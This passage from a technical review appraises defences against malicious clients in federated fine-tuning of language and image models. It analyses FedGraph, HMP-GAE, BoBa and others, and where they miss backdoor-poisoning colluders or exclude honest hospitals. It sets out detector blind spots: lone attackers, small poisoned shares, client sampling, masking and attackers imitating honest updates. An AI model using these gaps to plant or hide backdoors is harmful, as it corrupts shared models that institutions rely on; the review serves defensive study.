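2. A small network combines this change with the client's description from the previous round to produce a short list of numbers.
3. The server draws a hyperedge around each client and its s nearest neighbours.
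4. Each hyperedge averages its members' lists, and each client then averages the lists of the hyperedges it belongs to. Trainable weights transform the result at both stages.
5. A decoder tries to rebuild two things: which clients belong to each hyperedge, and which pairs share one.
6. The server processes the previous round's data again with the current network and measures how far each client's description has moved.
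7. It combines the two reconstruction errors and this movement into a score ζ, after dividing each by its median across clients. It then multiplies the client's usual weight by exp(−ζ/τ), where τ is a setting, and rescales the weights to add up to one.

If the three parts count equally and τ is 1, a client at twice the median on all three keeps about 5 per cent of a typical client's weight. HMP-GAE can therefore reduce a suspicious client's influence without having to flag it. Its training signal comes from rebuilding the graph and from consistency with the previous round, so it also needs no labelled attacks.

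The server computes the hyperedges from the distances between pairs of clients, so they add no information beyond those distances. They may also work less well against larger groups of colluders. With two colluders and s = 3, each colluder's hyperedge must include two honest clients, which makes an irregular pattern. Four colluders could fill their hyperedges without any honest clients, and the decoder might rebuild that pattern as easily as an honest one. Comparing with the previous round would not help much if the colluders behaved consistently from the start.

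Li and colleagues tested HMP-GAE on two tasks, sorting news articles into four topics and questions into ten. They used a Qwen-2.5 model with about 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama-3.2 model with about 1.2 billion, and compared HMP-GAE with Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and FLTrust. Average accuracy over 50 rounds was:

| Task | Model | Best other defence | HMP-GAE | HMP-GAE without hypergraph message passing |
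|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Qwen | 88.00% | 88.95% | 88.58% |
| News | Llama | 90.23% | 91.44% | 91.15% |
| Questions | Qwen | 60.40% | 61.12% | 59.73% |
| Questions | Llama | 65.51% | 66.54% | 66.28% |

HMP-GAE was the most accurate in all four settings, but by at most 1.2 points. Hypergraph message passing added less than half a point in three of them. The paper does not report accuracy with no attack or with no defence, so it is unclear how much harm the attack could do. It also does not name the attack or report variation between repeated runs.

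Li and colleagues also claim that HMP-GAE reduced the uncertainty of the final model's classifications by 44 per cent compared with the best alternative. That is the largest of four results, and the smallest is 0.5 per cent. They acknowledge that a model can be confident in a wrong classification.

The clearest evidence of detection comes from the client weights in the news task, where two of the seven clients were malicious. HMP-GAE reduced both malicious clients' weights to nearly zero and kept all five honest clients. FoolsGold also suppressed the malicious clients but excluded one honest client for most of the training. The result is promising, but two attackers among seven clients is an easy case for a method that looks for departures from the majority.

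### Sign flipping and changes over time

In *Detection of Malicious Clients in Federated Learning Using Graph Neural Network* (2025), Sharma and Marchang represent each client's model as a directed graph with statistics for its layers, so the edges lie within one model rather than between clients. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, then checks the model for sign flipping, an attack that reverses the signs of the model's parameters.

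On handwritten characters, with 15 or 35 per cent of clients malicious, the detector found every attacker and flagged no honest client at any threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. The threshold suggests that the detector is a classifier that outputs the probability of an attack, and such classifiers normally learn from labelled examples. The reported experiments vary the share of attackers and how often they attack, but not the type of attack. Sign flipping is also easy to detect. A fixed rule could find it without any training, because a model with every sign reversed has a cosine similarity of −1 to the original.

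Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce FedGNC in *A semantic-aware GNN malicious node detection framework via training-bias timing-sequence modeling*. FedGNC tracks how each client's updates and its relations to other clients change over time, and treats a suspicious shift as evidence that the client is malicious. FedCut smooths out sudden changes because it averages similarities over many rounds. FedGNC's detector builds on GraphSAGE, a method that learns how to combine a node's attributes with those of its neighbours.

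Liang and colleagues report that detection accuracy was 5 to 10 per cent higher than the baseline and about 3 per cent higher than competing methods, across data poisoning, model poisoning and combined attacks. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many malicious clients were missed or how many honest ones were flagged. If a tenth of the clients are malicious, a detector that flags nobody is 90 per cent accurate. GraphSAGE can learn with or without labels, and it is unclear whether FedGNC learned from labelled attacks. It is also unclear whether it was tested on attacks absent from its training.

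### Persistence diagrams

A persistence diagram summarises the shape of a set of points. Suppose the server joins all points closer than some distance and slowly increases that distance. Separate groups merge, and loops appear and later fill in. The diagram plots the distance at which each group or loop appears against the distance at which it disappears.

*Topology-Driven Defense* (Alipourjeddi and Miri, 2025) calculates a diagram from the shared model's weights after every round and raises an alarm if the diagram differs from the previous one by more than a threshold, 0.05 in the paper's example. The method uses no neural network and needs no labelled attacks. It detects tampering with the averaged model at the server rather than malicious clients. The usual threat model in this field rules out such tampering, and the method cannot trace a change to a client.

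The simulated attacker added random noise to the averaged weights every fifth round. With ten clients, 20 rounds and a noise level of 0.1, the method detected every attack on a digit classifier and raised no false alarms. On photographs, it detected 75 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms in 18 per cent of clean rounds. However, the results also list a 60 per cent detection rate for digits at a noise level of zero, when there was nothing to detect, which casts doubt on the other figures.

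A server could instead calculate a persistence diagram from the clients' updates. The distances at which groups merge would be the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree. HDBSCAN already uses that tree in FLAME and FedGraph, so only the loops in the diagram would provide new information.

### Learned detectors compared with fixed rules

Training a detector on labelled attacks requires simulating them first, and the detector may fail on attacks that look different from the simulated ones. G²uardFL and HMP-GAE avoid this problem but have very little data to train on. In the photograph task, G²uardFL describes each client with 280 numbers. A single layer that reduces these to 32 has 8,960 weights, but the ten clients in a round form only 45 pairs, so a network of that size could memorise the graph. This is a greater risk for HMP-GAE, because a network that memorises every edge has low reconstruction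 errors for both honest and malicious clients.

Fixed rules need no training, but someone still has to choose their settings, such as FedGraph's edge threshold. Learned detectors also have settings to choose, and G²uardFL and HMP-GAE have more of them than FedGraph.

Learning also takes more computation. With seven clients, comparing every pair of updates takes about three multiplications per entry for each client. If HMP-GAE uses ten training steps and lists of 32 numbers, its first layer alone takes about 350 multiplications per entry for each client. Li and colleagues describe the overhead as low but report no run times. G²uardFL probably needs less computation than HMP-GAE because its network processes short lists of statistics instead of whole updates.

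Fixed rules are also easier to explain to an excluded client. With FedGraph, the server can tell a hospital that its updates had a similarity above 0.8 to those of three other clients, while most clients had no such neighbours. An auditor with access to the updates could check this. HMP-GAE's server can report which of the three parts of the score was high, but the reason it was high depends on the network's weights. G²uardFL's decisions also depend on benign scores that start at random, so the server could exclude a hospital in one run and keep it in another with the same updates.

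## When do these detectors miss malicious clients?

Similarity-based detectors struggle to find a malicious client that acts alone, because no other malicious client sends similar updates. Fung and colleagues found this weakness in FoolsGold, and FedGraph shares it. In the main FedGraph tests, four of the ten clients were malicious, but Chen and colleagues also ran tests with one, two and three.

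### Fewer attackers

These are the averages over the five attacks, with attack success rates (ASR) measured on inputs with the trigger:

| Malicious clients out of ten | TPR | FPR | ASR, no defence | ASR, FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 85.0% | 7.0% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 64.7% | 6.3% | 37.9% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 95.5% | 2.3% | 68.1% | 0.0% |

(The last row comes from the negative-sentiment task on LLaMA2. The paper does not name the task for the other rows, but the attacks rarely succeeded without the trigger, which fits negative sentiment or refusal.)

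With one malicious client, the TPR was 40 per cent under CTBA and 30 per cent under the other four attacks. These figures fit ten rounds of training, so the server caught the attacker in three or four rounds out of ten. That is still better than chance, since removing the same number of clients at random, about 1.4 per round, would have caught the attacker about 14 per cent of the time.

Whether FedGraph can detect a lone attacker depends on how similar the honest updates are. If the nine honest clients form a clique, the attacker stands out as the only client without neighbours. If the honest updates are too different to pass the edge threshold, no client has neighbours, and all ten have the fingerprint (0, 0, 0). FedGraph's premise is that honest updates are scattered, so it cannot detect a lone attacker when its premise holds. It can distinguish two colluders joined by an edge, because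 each has a degree of 1 while the scattered honest clients have a degree of 0.

More attackers did not always make detection easier. With three malicious clients, FedGraph caught 73 to 80 per cent of malicious updates under four of the attacks, but only five of 30 (16.67 per cent) under Sleeper. Filtering under Sleeper therefore reduced the malicious share of accepted updates only from 30 to 27 per cent. The backdoor worked 34.0 per cent of the time, compared with 30.9 per cent without a defence. With about 100 test prompts, this difference could easily be chance, so FedGraph gave no measurable protection.

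Chen and colleagues do not discuss this result, and its cause is unclear. FedGraph caught 85 per cent of malicious updates with two Sleeper attackers and 92.5 per cent with four, so Sleeper is not unusually hard to detect. The colluders' similarity may have fallen just below 0.8 in most rounds, which would have removed the edges between them. Or an accidental edge may have linked an honest client to a malicious one, like the edge that ruined detection in the earlier bridge example. The graphs from those rounds would show what happened, but the paper does not include them.

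### Less poisoned data

An attacker can also keep the same number of clients and poison less of their data. In the main tests, each malicious client poisoned half of its data. Chen and colleagues also tried four other shares, apparently with four malicious clients each time:

| Share of data poisoned | TPR | FPR | ASR, no defence | ASR, FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 28.3% | 0.2% |
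| 40% | 85.5% | 7.3% | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 95.5% | 2.3% | 68.1% | 0.0% |
| 60% | 92.5% | 4.2% | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| 80% | 94.0% | 3.0% | 74.8% | 0.0% |

(For 20 per cent, the paper's text gives an average ASR of 38.33 per cent with no defence, but its five results average 28.33.)

The FPR for 60 per cent poisoning excludes the VPI attack, for which the paper reports both an FPR and a TPR of 100 per cent. Those figures would mean that the server rejected all ten clients in every round, but FedGraph's settings let it remove at most four. The FPR is probably a misprint for zero, which is the FPR under VPI when clients poisoned 50 or 80 per cent of their data.

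When attackers poisoned less data, FedGraph detected a smaller share of the malicious clients, and its TPR fell by about ten points. The backdoor attacks still almost never succeeded.

### Does stealth cost effectiveness?

Chen and colleagues accept that an attacker who knows about FedGraph might use fewer clients or poison less data to avoid detection. They reply that both changes also weaken the attack. The attacker could try to compensate by multiplying the malicious updates by a larger factor, but when Chen and colleagues raised this factor from 1.2 to 2, the model collapsed and produced text such as "2024 2024". Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) make much the same argument for their own detector in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*.

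With no defence, a lone attacker succeeded only 10 per cent of the time on average, and three of the five attacks never succeeded. The 2020 survey *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* describes a similar result in a much larger federation, where one of 1,000 clients was malicious and 1 per cent of clients took part in each round. The attacker planted a backdoor, but it worked poorly and lasted only a short time after the server selected the malicious client.

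Even a lone attacker can be effective. With no defence, one malicious client using CTBA reached an ASR of 37 per cent. FedGraph reduced this to 1 per cent even though it caught the client in only four rounds out of ten, perhaps because the backdoor faded in the rounds that excluded the client. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a small share of attackers also did real damage. When two of 20 clients were malicious and there was no defence, the backdoor in a model that sorts questions by topic worked 27 per cent of the time if clients had similar data and 21 per cent if they did not.

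The three-client Sleeper result directly contradicts the reply, because the attackers mostly escaped detection and lost none of their effect. Using fewer clients even helped them, since under FedGraph, Sleeper succeeded 34 per cent of the time with three attackers and never with four.

This could be an unlucky training run, but the same doubt applies to the results that support the reply. With no defence, VPI succeeded 36 per cent of the time with two attackers, 4 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Adding a third attacker should not make the attack so much less effective. With results this erratic, the runs would need to be repeated to establish a trade-off between stealth and effectiveness.

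The tests were also short. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) describes known attacks in which each round's change is small enough to pass for ordinary variation between honest clients, but the changes add up over time. Such an attack might achieve little in ten rounds but much more in several hundred.

A more basic problem is that the attackers in these tests did not try to hide. They ran the standard attacks with fewer clients or less poisoned data, so the results only show how much effectiveness an attacker loses by scaling an attack down. How much an attacker would lose by designing an attack to avoid detection was not tested.

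### When the server samples clients

All ten clients took part in every round of the FedGraph tests, so the number of malicious clients stayed constant. When a server samples clients from a larger population, that number can vary between rounds.

If the population is very large and the server draws ten clients at random, the number of malicious ones follows a binomial distribution:

| Malicious share of population | None or one in the sample | Two to four | Five or more |
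|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73.6% | 26.2% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 37.6% | 59.1% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 14.9% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| 40% | 4.6% | 58.7% | 36.7% |

FedGraph fails when half or more of the clients sampled in a round are malicious, and it usually misses a malicious client that is the only one in the sample. When 40 per cent of all clients are malicious, about 37 per cent of rounds lack an honest majority, and about 5 per cent contain at most one malicious client. When 20 per cent are malicious, few rounds lack an honest majority, but 27 per cent contain exactly one malicious client.

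Larger samples help. With 40 per cent of the population malicious, the chance that at least half of the sample is malicious falls to about 10 per cent for 50 clients and 3 per cent for 100. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, explain this with the variance of the malicious share in a sample, which is approximately

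$$\frac{q(1-q)}{k}$$

where q is the malicious share of the population and k is the number of clients in the sample. For q = 0.4, the standard deviation is about 15 percentage points with ten clients and 5 points with 100.

They also calculate how the risk builds up. If each round is independent and has probability P of a dangerous sample, the chance of at least one such round in W rounds is

$$1-(1-P)^W$$

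If 40 per cent of clients are malicious and each round samples ten, malicious clients have an 84 per cent chance of forming a majority in at least one of ten rounds.

Maric and Abbas simulated 200 clients, 15 per cent of them malicious, and gave each client a 2 per cent chance of taking part in a round. The malicious share passed their limit of 33 per cent in more than 21 per cent of rounds. Rounds had four participants on average, and one attacker among three is enough to pass that limit. With a limit of one half, which is closer to what FedGraph needs, their formula puts the figure at about 10 per cent of rounds. They stress that the defence's guarantee no longer holds once the limit is passed, but that the attack does not always succeed.

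Random sampling is also the favourable case for the detector. If 20 per cent of the population is malicious but each malicious client is four times as likely to take part as an honest one, malicious clients make up half of an average round.

Otsuka and colleagues state that when most of the sampled clients are malicious, no aggregation rule that uses only the current round's updates can reliably tell malicious clients from honest ones. FoolsGold's success against a large majority of sybils does not disprove this, because malicious clients need not be as uniform as those sybils were.

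In one set of experiments, five of 25 clients were malicious. When each client had a 10 per cent chance of taking part in a round, malicious clients would have outnumbered honest ones in about 7 per cent of rounds. An image classifier trained with standard methods collapsed during the first pass through the data, even though the server used a robust alternative to plain averaging.

One remedy is for the server to store a momentum vector for every client, which is a running combination of the client's past training steps. In each round, the server combines the new vectors from the sampled clients with the stored vectors from the other clients, so the malicious share stays at 20 per cent. This method had the best final accuracy in most settings but performed poorly with some aggregation rules.

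FedGraph could store updates in the same way, but old updates may distort the graph, because two honest clients may look different if their updates start from different versions of the model. Otsuka and colleagues gradually shrink a stored vector while its client is absent, but this would not reduce the vector's influence on FedGraph's edges, because cosine similarity ignores length.

Maric and Abbas suggest waiting until enough updates have arrived. In a simulation with an average of six participants per round, they tried two methods, skipping any round with fewer than eight participants and saving updates until there were eight. Both prevented the errors caused by small rounds, but skipping rounds slowed training considerably. They used the median of each parameter rather than a graph-based detector. For FedGraph, eight clients would still be a small sample, and saved updates would again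 come from different versions of the model.

Some defences don't need an honest majority. *Bant* (2025) has a version for partial participation that requires only one honest device in each round, and the server counts as an honest device. It weights the updates to minimise the loss on a trial function instead of looking for the largest group. But if that loss measures performance on ordinary inputs, it may not reveal a backdoor.

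### When colluders hide one another

Some detectors judge a client by comparing it with its nearest neighbours, so a malicious client can look normal if many of its neighbours are also malicious. This effect, called masking, can protect colluders even when they are all far from the honest group.

Zhang and colleagues designed their detector to deal with masking. It compares the behaviour of clients' models instead of their updates:

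1. The server runs the same test inputs, 100 from each class, through every client's model.
2. For each model, it calculates the cosine distance between the outputs for every pair of inputs. The resulting table, called a representational dissimilarity matrix, shows which inputs the model treats as alike.
3. It measures how far apart two clients are by subtracting the correlation between their tables from 1.
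4. It gives each client an outlier score and removes every client whose score is above a threshold, usually 1.5.
5. It recalculates the scores for the remaining clients and repeats step 4 until no score is above the threshold.

The score is the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a client with the density around its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{LOF}(i)=\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\frac{\rho_j}{\rho_i}$$

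N(i) contains the clients nearest to client i, and its size is half the number of remaining clients, rounded down. The density ρ is the inverse of the average distance to those neighbours, after an adjustment that smooths out very short distances. A client scores about 1 when its density is similar to its neighbours', and more when its density is lower.

Suppose six of ten clients are honest and have a density of 2.2. Three malicious clients have a density of 1, and a fourth, farther out, has a density of 0.5. Each malicious client's five nearest neighbours are the other three malicious clients and two honest ones. If the densities stay the same after a removal, the scores are:

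| Clients | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| 6 honest | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 malicious | 1.38 | 1.60 |
| 1 distant malicious | 2.96 | removed |

A single pass with a threshold of 1.5 catches only the distant client. Once that client is removed, nine clients remain, and each has four neighbours instead of five. Half the neighbours of the other malicious clients are now honest, which raises the malicious clients' scores above the threshold.

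Zhang and colleagues prove that as the server removes clients, the lower bound on the score of any remaining malicious client does not fall. This supports the method but does not guarantee detection, because the bound can rise and still be below the threshold. At least one malicious client must also score above the threshold at the start. If all four in the example had a density of 1, each would score 1.48 and the server would not remove any clients.

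For such cases, the server can lower the threshold. It finds the clients whose average distance from the others is above the mean and uses their average score as the new threshold. To avoid flagging honest clients when there is no attack, it lowers the threshold only if these clients are far enough apart. Zhang and colleagues set that limit from honest clients' distances in early rounds because they assume attackers usually wait until the model has nearly converged. An attacker active from the first round, as in the FedGraph tests, could distort the limit.

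Tests of the detector used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, on three image tasks and two text tasks. When the clients had similar data, the detector missed no malicious clients and wrongly flagged 1.4 per cent of honest ones. When their data was heterogeneous, it missed 0.6 per cent and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent. Each task involved only 30 malicious clients for each kind of data, so these low rates are less precise than they look. The attack success rate was at most 4.9 per cent in tests with continuous attacks and four malicious clients, and at most 4.2 per cent in a test with 20 clients, two to eight of them malicious.

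The published comparisons do not include a version that stops after one pass, so they do not show how much the repeated removal contributes. Much of the success may come from comparing the models' outputs. The method also needs clean test data, and it does not suit secure aggregation because it needs access to each client's model.

### Testing against an informed attacker

Attackers who know the defence can imitate the relations among honest updates. *FedGuard* (2025), a paper on another defence, states that similarity-based methods are ineffective against malicious updates that closely resemble honest ones.

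Zhang and colleagues tested one stealthy attack, in which the malicious clients kept their updates close to the previous round's average honest update. Their detector caught every malicious client. But that attack targets detectors that inspect updates, while theirs inspects outputs, so the test does not show how it would perform against attackers who knew which detector they faced. Otsuka and colleagues are more open about this gap. They tested one attack they consider a natural adaptive strategy, but acknowledge that it does not cover every attack that could exploit their stored vectors, and leave dedicated attacks to future work.

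A convincing test of FedGraph would use attacks designed against its graph and clustering step. The evaluators would report what the attackers know, including the edge threshold and the honest updates, and how much effort they spent finding the best attack. They would vary the number of malicious clients from one to just under half of all clients, with and without client sampling, and run training long enough for small effects to accumulate.

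For every attack, the researchers would report the true and false positive rates in each round, not just the averages. They would also report the attack success rate with and without the trigger, the success rate of the same attack with no defence, and the model's performance on ordinary inputs. Repeated runs would show whether a result like the three-client Sleeper failure is due to chance.

Plotting each attack's TPR against its ASR would test the stealth argument. If the argument is right, no attack should have both a low TPR and a high ASR.

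## When do they exclude honest clients?

An honest client's update depends on its data, so a client with unusual data sends an unusual update. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), whose defence *BoBa* groups clients by the data they hold, point out that an outlier can come from unusual data, an attack or both. The assumption that similar updates come from colluders can also fail, because two honest clients with the same unusual data can send updates as similar as those of colluders.

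### One unusual hospital, or two

Suppose ten honest hospitals fine-tune a model together and the server runs FedGraph. Nine of them treat similar patients, and their updates have a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.85. The tenth specialises in a rare disease, and its update has a similarity of 0.4 to each of the others. The nine form a clique, so each has a degree of 8, while the tenth has no edges and a degree of 0. HDBSCAN puts the nine in the accepted cluster and labels the tenth an outlier. A lone attacker among nine similar hospitals would produce the same graph.

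Suppose that eight of the hospitals treat different patients, so none of them has a similarity above 0.8 to any other hospital. The other two specialise in the rare disease and have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. These two each have a degree of 1, and the other eight have a degree of 0. The server keeps the eight and removes the pair, just as it would remove two colluders.

Other detectors can make the same mistakes. FLAME looks for a dense majority among the updates, and it flagged about half of the honest clients in the FedGraph tests. FoolsGold would remove the pair of specialists because its correction for accidental resemblance does not protect two clients that are each other's closest match. FedCut can mistake such pairs for imitators.

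### FedGraph with more and less varied data

Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph at several levels of heterogeneity, using the negative-sentiment task on LLaMA2 with four malicious clients out of ten. A lower Dirichlet parameter α means that the clients' data differ more:

| α | Average TPR | Average FPR | TPR under Sleeper | FPR under Sleeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85.25% | 5.00% | 56.25% | 15.00% |
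| 0.5 | 93.55% | 2.83% | 90.00% | 4.17% |
| 10 | 98.25% | 1.00% | 96.25% | 2.50% |
| 100 | 98.25% | 0.67% | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| Identical distributions | 91.75% | 3.00% | 95.00% | 2.50% |

Detection was worst at α = 0.1, mostly because of one attack, Sleeper. The percentages are consistent with 20 rounds of training, or 120 decisions about honest clients for each attack. If so, FedGraph wrongly flagged 30 honest updates at α = 0.1, 18 of them under Sleeper. Without Sleeper, the average TPR would be 92.5 per cent and the average FPR 2.5 per cent, much the same as at α = 0.5.

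FedGraph assumes that honest updates are scattered, but varied data can also create small groups of similar honest clients, which is probably why such data hurt FedGraph. At α = 0.1, most clients hold texts mainly from one or two of the five length groups, and with ten clients, some must share a main group. Their updates could pass the edge threshold, like those of the two specialist hospitals. This does not explain why varied data hurt FedGraph so much more against Sleeper than against the other attacks.

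The result for identical distributions is also puzzling, because it should be almost the same as for α = 100. At that value, a client's share of each length group typically differs from 20 per cent by only about 2 percentage points. More than half of the drop in TPR comes from MTBA, the attack that uses any one of three triggers. The TPR for MTBA was 95 per cent at α = 100 and 76.25 per cent with identical distributions, a difference of 15 malicious updates out of 80. The defence would only have to miss all four colluders in four more rounds to produce that difference. Chance is therefore a better explanation than the data distribution, and it may account for some of the other differences in the table.

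Chen and colleagues write that heterogeneity substantially strengthens the attacks, but their figures show the opposite. With no defence, the average attack success rate was 56 per cent at α = 0.1 and 73 per cent at α = 100. (Their text gives 61.82 per cent for α = 0.1, which is the figure for α = 0.5.)

The attack success rate also does not show how many honest clients a defence excludes. Under Sleeper at α = 0.1, FedGraph accepted 35 of 80 malicious updates and rejected 18 of 120 honest ones, yet the backdoor never worked, so the defence would look perfect if judged by the success rate alone.

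This was a mild test because the clients' texts differed mainly in length. Dividing the data by subject or language would better test whether FedGraph can distinguish honest clients with specialised data from attackers.

### When attackers are rare

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false flags if nearly all the clients are honest. If q is the malicious share of the clients, the share of flags that fall on honest clients is

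$$\frac{(1-q)\,\mathrm{FPR}}{(1-q)\,\mathrm{FPR}+q\,\mathrm{TPR}}$$

The FedGraph tests with one to four malicious clients show the effect. Converting the published rates into numbers of flags, on the assumption of ten rounds for each of the five attacks, gives these totals:

| Malicious clients out of ten | Malicious updates flagged | Honest updates flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
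| 1 | 16 | 52 | 76% |
| 2 | 85 | 28 | 25% |
| 3 | 97 | 22 | 18% |
| 4 | 191 | 7 | 4% |

With one malicious client, about three out of four flags were for honest clients. A server that permanently banned every flagged client would soon ban more honest clients than malicious ones.

Part of the increase comes from FedGraph's worse detection rates with fewer attackers, but base rates alone can have a large effect. Suppose FedGraph kept its main results, a TPR of 95.5 per cent and an FPR of 2.33 per cent, in a federation of 1,000 clients with ten attackers. In a typical round it would flag nine or ten attackers and about 23 honest clients, so about 71 per cent of its flags would be false.

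### Training without an attacker

If no client is malicious, every flagged client is honest. Federations of hospitals or banks may well normally have no attackers, but Chen and colleagues do not report a run without them. FedGraph would remove nobody if the honest clients all formed one clique or if none of them had edges. In the example with two specialists, it would remove two clients.

Some other papers do include runs without attackers. Wang and colleagues trained an image classifier on small photographs and reached an accuracy of 72.0 per cent with BoBa, against 71.1 per cent with plain averaging and 69.1 per cent with Krum. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer*, also ran such a test of their defence, FLAC, on two time-series datasets. FLAC was about as accurate as plain averaging. Krum was much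 less accurate, which they attribute to it excluding many clients.

These runs show that a defence does not have to lower overall accuracy when there is no attack. However, neither paper reports how many honest clients its defence excluded in these runs, and accuracy alone does not reveal that number.

### When no cluster is large enough

FedGraph accepts only a cluster that contains more than half of the clients. If none exists, every client is an outlier with a score of zero. The server calculates each client's weight by dividing its score by the sum of all scores, which in this case would be zero divided by zero. A program that does not check for this could overwrite every trainable parameter with an invalid value.

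Whether this can happen depends on a setting that Chen and colleagues do not mention. The earlier examples treated the whole federation as a possible cluster, so the algorithm always had at least one candidate. By default, the widely used Python implementation of HDBSCAN does not accept a single cluster that grows out of the whole data set. Two clusters cannot each contain more than half of the clients, so under the default setting the algorithm would label every client an outlier in every round. FedGraph kept about six clients per round in its main tests, so its code must change this setting or handle the case another way.

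In such rounds, the server can keep the old model, but training may never progress if the honest clients' data remain very different. It can instead average all the updates, but then it has no protection when the honest majority is hardest to find. FLAC does something similar when its clustering would flag more than half of the clients. The server ignores the clustering, because Yuan and colleagues consider a malicious majority unrealistic, but it still shortens overlong updates, which limits the harm an attacker can do.

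### A second look at excluded clients

*FedDLAD* tries to bring wrongly excluded clients back. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It calculates the cosine distance between every pair of clients' models and gives each client an outlier score, which is high when the client has only weak connections to its neighbours. The scores divide the clients into a trusted and an untrusted group.
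2. It examines every parameter separately and finds the range that covers most clients' values. If a client's value lies outside that range, the server reverses its sign.
3. It averages the trusted clients' updates to make a reference update.
4. It calculates the cosine similarity between each untrusted update and the reference, discards the negative results and pardons the clients with the highest similarities, up to a fixed number.
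5. It adds the pardoned updates to the average, and gives more weight to those closer to the reference.

The tests used 50 clients, 20 per cent of them malicious, and half of the clients took part in each round. With heterogeneous data, the fourth and fifth steps had these effects:

| Images | Accuracy without pardon | Accuracy with pardon | ASR without pardon | ASR with pardon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
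| Clothing | 86.7% | 87.7% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| House numbers | 89.3% | 90.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Photographs | 74.4% | 76.2% | 8.2% | 4.7% |

Pardoning raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average, and the backdoor became more successful on only one of the three data sets. The gain was still 1.2 points when all clients had similar data, so the first step seems to exclude useful clients even without much heterogeneity.

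The method is less suited to clients with very unusual data, because it readmits the excluded clients that most resemble the trusted ones. Suppose the server has excluded an ordinary hospital with a similarity of 0.6 to the reference, an attacker with 0.5 and a specialist hospital with 0.1. If it can readmit two clients, it readmits the ordinary hospital and the attacker. If it can readmit three, the specialist hospital gets only 8 per cent of their combined weight.

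The second step can harm a specialist more than exclusion would. Suppose nine hospitals send values between 1 and 2 for one parameter, averaging 1.5, and a specialist sends 9 because that parameter helps to recognise its rare disease. The average over all ten is 2.25, or 1.5 without the specialist. If the server changes the 9 to −9, the average over all ten falls to 0.45, so the specialist's data push the model away from what the specialist learned. Reversing signs stopped backdoors much better than replacing unusual values with zero or the median, but the experiments do not measure its effect on honest clients with rare data.

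### Grouping clients by their data

BoBa tries to compare each client only with clients that hold similar data. Like FedGrad, it infers a client's mix of classes from the last layer of the network. For each class s, the server estimates

$$u_s=\sum_j (y_{j,s}-p_{j,s})\,o_j$$

where the sum runs over the client's training examples. The label y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, p is the probability that the model gives to the class, and o is the total input to the last layer, which is never negative in the networks that Wang and colleagues consider. If the model gives a picture of a dog a 20 per cent chance of being a dog, 50 per cent of being a cat and 30 per cent of being a horse, the differences are +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3. Only the correct class has a positive value, so a high total suggests that the client has many examples of that class.

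For each class, the server then groups the clients that have many examples of it. A client can belong to several groups, and an algorithm trims the groups so that they are similar in size and each client belongs to a similar number of groups. Within each group, the server finds each client's nearest neighbours, up to half the group, and gives each neighbour one vote. Clients with more votes get more weight in the average.

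In the experiments, five of the 50 clients were malicious and ten clients took part in each round. Across three sets of images and four attacks, the attack success rate was 0 to 0.9 per cent with BoBa and 2 to 96 per cent with plain averaging. On the photographs, all four attacks exceeded the 0.1 per cent upper limit stated in the abstract. BoBa was also 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than plain averaging on the photographs.

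The clients' data differed less than the term "non-IID" may suggest. By default, Wang and colleagues spread 60 per cent of the data evenly over the clients. They sorted the remaining 40 per cent by class, cut it into 1,000 pieces and gave each client 20. If they handed out the pieces at random, the average client would have about nine of the ten classes from this part alone. The tests did not include a client that held the only examples of a class, as a hospital might for a disease.

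If only one hospital had patients with a particular disease, its update would have no peers to be compared with in the group for that disease. A second hospital with the same patients would solve the problem, because the two could support each other. Two colluders who trained on a class that nobody else held might gain support in the same way. Like FedGrad, BoBa needs a manageable number of classes.

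BoBa can exclude honest clients even when its comparisons work as intended. In each round, the server discards updates from clients whose trust score in the previous round was below the median. In the experiments, up to five of the previous round's ten participants fall below it, and each has a one-in-five chance of taking part again. Even with no attacker, the server would therefore discard an average of up to one of its ten updates per round. If every client took part in every round, it could discard nearly half.

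The weights can have a similar effect. In the published formula, they rise exponentially with the number of votes, so an honest client with three votes fewer than another gets only a twentieth of its weight. Wang and colleagues do not report a false positive rate, and with weights this uneven, that rate would not measure how much influence honest clients lose.

### Clustering at two levels

FLAC combines two detectors that both use a distance between clients reflecting the direction of their models' weights and of their recent changes. The coarse detector cuts a spanning tree in two and flags the tighter group, much as Ranjan and colleagues' method does. The fine detector looks for outliers using DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm related to HDBSCAN. The server removes every client that either detector flags.

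Yuan and colleagues report that FLAC rejected more than 90 per cent of attackers on eight sets of time series. On one of them, measurements from electrical devices, the spanning tree identified 170 attackers and DBSCAN identified 165. They had 122 in common, so together they found 213. However, an honest client has to pass both tests, so the combined FPR cannot be lower than that of either detector alone. The paper does not give FLAC's FPR.

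To handle rounds without attackers, FLAC checks whether DBSCAN puts all the clients in one group. If it does, the server treats them all as honest. But the similarity cut-off is relative, because DBSCAN treats roughly the closest 60 per cent of pairs as neighbours, which is about 27 of the 45 pairs among ten clients. Nine ordinary hospitals form 36 pairs, so all 27 could be among these hospitals and leave the specialist hospital without a neighbour. The check would then fail even though every client was honest.

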